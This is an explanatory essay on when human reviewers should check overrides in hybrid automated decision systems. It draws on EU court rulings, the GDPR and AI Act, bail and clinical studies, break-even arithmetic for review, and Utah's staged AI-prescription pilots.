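EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that use their personal data. The dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, was over what that information includes. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer asked the company that made the assessment how it had reached the result.

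The Court of Justice held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. The court suggested that the company might meet this duty by telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

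A US notice only has to name the factors, while the European explanation should tell people something about how their data led to the result. The court's suggestion comes close to the prediction test. However, a US lender must send its reasons, or at least tell the applicant of the right to them, within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The European right that the customer relied on applies only if the person asks for an explanation.

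The word "actually" matters for overrides. In the hybrid loan example, suppose two more years in the same job would lower the scorecard's estimate from 35% to 30%. A lender that looked only at the scorecard might offer this as advice. But if the correction stayed at 22.5 points, the total would be 52.5% and the lender would still refuse. The scorecard's estimate would have to fall to 27.5% to reach the cut-off. The lender has to run the whole system to say truthfully what would have changed the result. This too is an inference, because the court did not have to decide how to explain a disagreement between two parts of a system.

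*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or account, and let them correct errors. This would help an applicant who was refused because of a false record that the notice didn't mention. But it wouldn't show which data mattered. If a model used a thousand variables, the applicant could get a complete and accurate list and still not know whether the scorecard or the correction had decided the case.

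### Finding out how often notices are wrong

These rules set out lenders' duties to applicants, but they don't show how often the reasons lenders give are wrong. The CFPB's examiners reported no error rate, and applicants can rarely detect a mistake. For example, someone whose notice cites "length of employment" has no way to know that they passed the scorecard and a different model rejected them.

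The records needed for a count may already exist. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, lenders generally have to keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. An examiner could sample applications that a hybrid system refused, find those that the scorecard alone would have approved, and count how many of those applicants received notices citing only scorecard factors.

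The examiner could also change the factors named in a notice to values typical of applicants who just pass, and run the system again. The applicant with 85 points would score 105 if the points for length of employment and existing debts rose to the averages just above the cut-off, so the reasons in that notice were enough to account for the refusal. Some accurate notices would fail this check, because a lender only has to give the principal reasons and an applicant may have many small weaknesses. But if most of the refusals in a sample still stood after these changes, the lender would need to correct its method of choosing reasons.

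## Whether every override should go to a person

An override is easy to find when a system stores both of its results. The hospital's software, for example, already holds the NEWS2 score and the final alert, so it only has to compare them. If the two conflict, at least one is wrong. The patient or borrower is also left without a usable reason, because nobody can read the correction in order to check or contest it. These are both reasons to consider sending every override to a person with the power to change it. Whether this reduces errors depends on how often the overrides are wrong and how well the reviewer can tell.

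### How many errors review would remove

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and 4% of them are overrides. Of these 4,000 overrides, 15% are wrong, compared with 3% of the other 96,000 decisions. That makes 600 wrong overrides and 2,880 other wrong decisions, or 3,480 errors. An override is five times as likely to be wrong as any other decision, but a person who reviewed every override would see only 17% of the errors.

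Reviewers also make mistakes. If they correct 70% of the wrong decisions they see and wrongly change 10% of the right ones, they fix 420 errors and introduce 340. The lender ends up with 80 fewer errors after 4,000 reviews. At ten minutes a review, that is more than eight hours of work for each error avoided. If the reviewers wrongly changed 13% of the right decisions, they would introduce 442 errors, and the lender would end up with 22 more errors than it had without review.

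Let *e* be the share of overrides that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that a reviewer spoils. A review removes an error with probability *e* × *s* and adds one with probability (1 − *e*) × *f*. It reduces errors on average only if the first is larger, which rearranges to

*e* > *f* / (*s* + *f*).

For this lender, the break-even error rate is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. The overrides are just above it, at 15%, and the other decisions are far below it, at 3%. If the lender's staff reviewed all 96,000 of those other decisions, they would correct 2,016 wrong ones and change 9,312 right ones to wrong.

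A reviewer who can't tell right overrides from wrong ones has equal values of *s* and *f*, and the break-even is then 50% whatever those values are. For example, reversing three in ten overrides at random would help only if most of the overrides were wrong.

So far every error has counted the same. If spoiling a right decision is *k* times as bad as leaving a wrong one in place, the break-even becomes *kf* / (*s* + *kf*). Suppose a hospital considers a missed deterioration five times as bad as a false alarm. When an override raises an alert, a reviewer who wrongly reverses it misses a sick patient, so *k* is 5 and the break-even rises to 42%. When an override cancels an alert, wrongly reversing it causes only a false alarm, so *k* is one fifth and the break-even falls to 2.8%. If 15% of each kind of override are wrong, the hospital should review the overrides that cancel alerts and leave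 the others alone.

### Going back to the readable part

A reviewer who sees a readable argument for one answer and an unexplained number for the other may side with the argument. In a yes-or-no decision, this is usually a mistake. Exactly one of the two answers is right, so if the override is right 85% of the time, the baseline is wrong in those same cases. Reverting all 4,000 overrides would then replace 600 errors with 3,400.

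The baseline can still be a good model. On its own, it would get 6,280 of the 100,000 decisions wrong, so it is right about 94% of the time. Its errors are concentrated in the cases where the second model gives a different answer. When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, the baseline and the override can both be wrong. For example, the baseline might predict pneumonia and the override heart failure when the patient has asthma.

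The table gives the number of wrong decisions per 100 overrides in a yes-or-no setting, with the same reviewer as before.

| Share of overrides that are wrong | Keep them all | Revert them all | Review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 95 | 11 |
| 15% | 15 | 85 | 13 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 88% | 88 | 12 | 28 |

Review is the best of the three options only when between 12.5% and 75% of overrides are wrong. The last row resembles the video model that Huang and colleagues studied. When that model got only its reasoning or only its answer right, the answer was wrong about 88% of the time. Its developers would do better to have software return the trace's conclusion than to pay people to review the overrides.

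### How well people judge when to depart from a score

The reviewer's two rates are invented, and real ones are hard to find. The best evidence on people who overrule scores comes from bail hearings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A points-based tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention, or 18% overall.

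Evaluating these overrides is difficult because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date, just as a refused borrower has no chance to repay. The court assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift, so Angelova and colleagues could use the defendants of the most lenient judges to estimate how the others would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a judge's leniency would not distort the comparison of accuracy.

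On average, the judges raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, when they overrode the tool. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool in these cases, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The two groups had similar experience and used the information in the score in similar ways, but they differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more emphasis on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

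These judges chose when to depart from the score, whereas a reviewer of overrides would get cases a second model had picked out. The judges also worked fast, usually deciding from a short report before a hearing of under five minutes. A reviewer with more time and a narrower question might do better. But given this result, it's unsafe to assume that a person who can reverse a decision will improve it. A lender also couldn't easily hire only people like the best 10%, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them.

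Some evidence supports the other side. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) found that reoffending fell when parole officers chose closer supervision than an algorithm recommended. This suggests that the officers' discretion was useful, although closer supervision might have reduced reoffending no matter whom the officers chose for it. The lenders' better results with a slider to adjust a credit model also suggest that discretion can help.

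Doctors in the simulated intensive care ward stopped 83% of the AI's unsafe recommendations and 29% of its safe ones. If stopping a safe dose counts as spoiling it, their break-even is 0.29 / 1.12, or 26%. At these measured rates, the lender's reviewers would correct 498 wrong overrides and spoil 986 right ones. The comparison is rough. It may overstate the harm of review, since a doctor who stops a safe dose may only delay it, but it may also overstate the benefit, since the unsafe doses were unusually easy to spot.

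Blame may also affect reviewers. The economist Albright studied a period when bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges who followed the algorithm would face less blame if the defendant reoffended. A reviewer of an override can cite either the system's reasoning or its decision as support, so they may pick whichever is easier to defend.

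### When the reviewer has an explanation to read

An explanation could help a reviewer by raising *s* more than *f*. Explanations seem to have raised both in a study by Maria De-Arteaga, Jakob Schoeffer and Niklas Kühl, which Gallaga describes in *When Should Humans Override AI?* The study used 134,436 short biographies. An AI predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor, and participants read biographies and decided whether to overrule it. Some saw explanations that highlighted relevant words such as "research", while others saw words such as "he" and "she" highlighted.

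Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. Their decisions with this explanation were no more accurate than with the others. Suspecting bias was reasonable, but a reader can't tell from a suspicious explanation whether a given prediction is wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who sees that an override has no readable basis can't tell from that whether the override is wrong.

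Explanations about fairness had slightly better results in an experiment on parole decisions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a small improvement in decisions but no significant reduction in automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny.

A fluent explanation can also lead reviewers to override an AI too rarely. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals to a competition for social projects. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who saw the AI's recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with them, especially when the AI recommended rejection. The written rationale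 increased compliance but did not improve the decisions.

The first report of this experiment found that both groups with AI did better than people alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in a newer version, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. The rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice, and led screeners to turn down more ideas that an expert panel would have advanced. The study treated the panel's view as correct, though experts can also misjudge a new idea. Still, a lender that asks a language model to justify each override in writing should expect its reviewers to approve more overrides, including wrong ones.

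Reviewers may read the explanation instead of the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's changes to a shift plan. When the screen showed an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They accepted about as many changes as they did without one and were no more confident.

### Alert fatigue

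A reviewer who corrects 70% of errors in a short trial may correct a smaller share over a full year. The lender's 4,000 overrides come to 16 each working day, and most of them are right. Research on *alert fatigue* suggests that people respond less to warnings as they receive more of them.

Most of this research concerns software that warns doctors about prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so dismissing them was often correct. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that primary care clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept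 a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders that had been repeated for the same patient. But their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time, which suggests that volume and repetition matter more than time.

Reviewer fatigue could erase the lender's small gain from review. If the share of errors that reviewers correct falls from 70% to 55% and they still spoil 10% of right decisions, they correct 330 overrides and spoil 340. If they start approving everything, both rates fall to zero and the number of errors returns to 3,480. The lender then pays for reviews that change no decisions, though it can still tell applicants that a person checked their case.

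### What the reviewer should see first

A lender could show its reviewers the file, the scorecard's reasoning and the override together. Or it could first show them only the file, have them record a judgment, and then tell them that the two parts disagreed and why.

In the word-puzzle experiment, a recommendation lowered people's threshold for saying yes, which supports the second approach. Benk and Miller found experts just as susceptible as novices, so hiring senior reviewers would not remove the effect.

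Whether people guessed before seeing the model's prediction made little difference in a larger trial with a different task. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs. People working alone were off by an average of 10.0 years, compared with 8.4 for those who saw a model's prediction immediately and 8.5 for those who guessed first. Faulty explanations did not significantly reduce people's trust in the model, even when they highlighted random patches of background.

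The people guessing ages had no argument against the model's prediction, whereas a reviewer of an override would have one. A test of evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against each option, is closer to the reviewer's situation. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found that people using evaluative AI to report illegal online content decided more accurately and coped better with the AI's errors than people given conventional explanations. They also took longer, a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

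Regardless of these results, asking for a judgment first also gives the lender a record of what each reviewer thought before and after seeing the contrary reasoning. Once the lender learns how the cases turned out, it can use this record to estimate *s* and *f* and find out whether the contrary reasoning improved the reviewers' decisions.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

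In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this to credit scores in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An outside company that supplies opaque corrections could therefore fall under Article 22 if lenders nearly always follow them. European data protection authorities also say that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from the article, so a tired reviewer who approves everything may give a lender no legal protection.

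The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 86 gives people affected by certain harmful decisions the right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

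Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in another part of the Act and appears to keep the original date. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU also postponed the rules that classify them.

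None of these provisions requires a review whenever an override occurs. Under Article 22, a person affected by the decision has to request one. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to step in, but it doesn't require them to examine particular cases. Its only rule about checking individual results is for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule applies because of the system's purpose, whether or not one part of the system overrode another.

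### What review can offer besides accuracy

Someone who favours automatic review could accept the arithmetic but object that it leaves out the applicant. An applicant refused for an unreadable reason can't find the mistake in it, and may not know to ask for a review. A reviewer can look for the mistake on the applicant's behalf. The reviewer can also collect new facts, which is more useful than rereading the file. A loan officer can phone an applicant to ask about an odd payment, and a doctor can repeat a kidney test. A reviewer who does this should turn far fewer right decisions into wrong ones, and if *f* fell from 10% to 2%, the break-even would drop from 12.5% to 2.8%.

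The best reply is that a lender that spends all its reviewing time on overrides never checks the cases of the other 2,880 people with wrong decisions. Their scorecards and outcomes agree, so nothing in the system flags them, but they have as much claim to a correct decision as anyone else. If the lender has enough staff to phone 4,000 applicants, it should first ask whether the applicants with overrides are the right ones to phone.

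### Choosing cases in other ways

The lender could review only the overrides most likely to be wrong. Suppose its records show that 36% are wrong in one group of 1,000, compared with 8% of the other 3,000. The lender could instead tell applicants that a second model had reversed the scorecard, and review only the cases of those who ask. If 400 ask and 40% of their decisions are wrong, that is a higher share than in the group the lender picked from its records. The table compares these options, assuming the original reviewer and using invented numbers throughout.

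| Cases reviewed | Reviews | Errors fixed | Right decisions spoiled | Net change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every override | 4,000 | 420 | 340 | 80 fewer |
| The most error-prone quarter of overrides | 1,000 | 252 | 64 | 188 fewer |
| Overrides that applicants contest | 400 | 112 | 24 | 88 fewer |
| A random 4,000 of the other decisions | 4,000 | 84 | 388 | 304 more |

Reviewing a quarter of the overrides removes more than twice as many errors as reviewing them all, because the other 3,000 are below the break-even point. The size of the disagreement might identify the right quarter, but it isn't obvious whether small or large disagreements are wrong more often. A narrow override, from 0.49 to 0.51, may be right only about half the time. A very large correction may come from strong evidence or from a typing error in the file. The lender would have to check its own records to find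 out.

Overrides are easier to rank by their stakes. A hospital could review every override that cancels an alert, and a lender could review every one that refuses a mortgage. This works when the harm from a mistake varies more than the chance of one, as in the hospital example, where the break-even was 2.8% for overrides in one direction and 42% for those in the other.

A system could also refer a case to a person when it is uncertain. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a screening tool that estimates how likely each application is to advance and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff must decide the applications marked "To Review". This approach can refer doubtful cases even when all of the system's parts agree, but it misses mistakes made with high confidence.

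*Learning to defer* goes further by training the system to predict whether it or a person would do better on each case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed the approach. In its simplest form, the system passes on a case when the person is more likely to be right. If the system has a 60% chance of being right and the reviewer has 55%, the system keeps the case even though it is unsure. If the chances are 90% and 95%, the case goes to the reviewer. The method needs many past cases in which both people's decisions and the correct answers are known. One difficulty, as the bail study shows, is that people differ widely and it may not be possible to tell from the data who is good.

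All these methods depend on how often different kinds of decision are wrong, which random audits can estimate. An audit of 400 overrides that found 15% wrong would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the true rate could be on either side of the 12.5% break-even. With 1,000 cases, the margin would be 2.2 points, and the lender could be fairly confident that review helps. The lender should also sample the other decisions, which contain 83% of the errors. The auditors need better evidence than the reviewers had, such as later repayments or a panel's verdict, or they will only measure whether two people agree.

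A lender can also log every override and its outcome without reviewing any of them, and tell each affected applicant that a second model reversed the scorecard's decision. The log makes the audits possible, and the disclosure lets applicants contest decisions. But applicants then have to challenge bad overrides themselves, and those with the least time or knowledge of the system are probably the least likely to do so.

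### Staged review in Utah

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 starts with complete review and reduces it as evidence accumulates. In it, Nolla Health uses AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot covers only adults and topical treatments, excludes severe acne, and runs until October 5, 2027. The state has relaxed some of its rules for the company but does not endorse the technology, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

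ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

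To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These conditions are sensible, but small numbers limit what they can establish. If physicians would agree with a system only 90% of the time in the long run, it would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% on 100 cases. Even if 500 patients had no serious events, the true rate could still be about one in 170. Agreement may also overstate accuracy if the physicians see the AI's choice before making their own.

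The third stage combines random audits with reviews triggered by certain events. A conflict inside the system isn't one of the listed events. If a patient's questionnaire suggested severe acne and the face scan suggested a mild case, a physician would be certain to see the case only if the system treated the conflict as an escalation.

An earlier Utah pilot has a rule closer to automatic review of overrides. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and its system must refer any case involving conflicting information to a physician, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The rule covers more than overrides, since two entries in a patient's record can conflict without either contradicting the final decision. In the pilot's first phase, a practitioner authorised every request, so the rule made little difference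 to who saw a case.

The advocacy group Public Citizen objects to pilots that reduce review in stages. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), written before the acne pilot began, warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A calculation supports this concern. If the acne system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 3% were wrong, the 10% sample would contain about three of the 30 errors. If the error rate then doubled, the sample would contain about six, but even at the old rate, about one month in 12 would have six or more by chance. Reviewers might need several months to be sure that anything had changed. Some errors would be noticed sooner because they caused side effects, but a prescription for a cream that did nothing probably wouldn't be.
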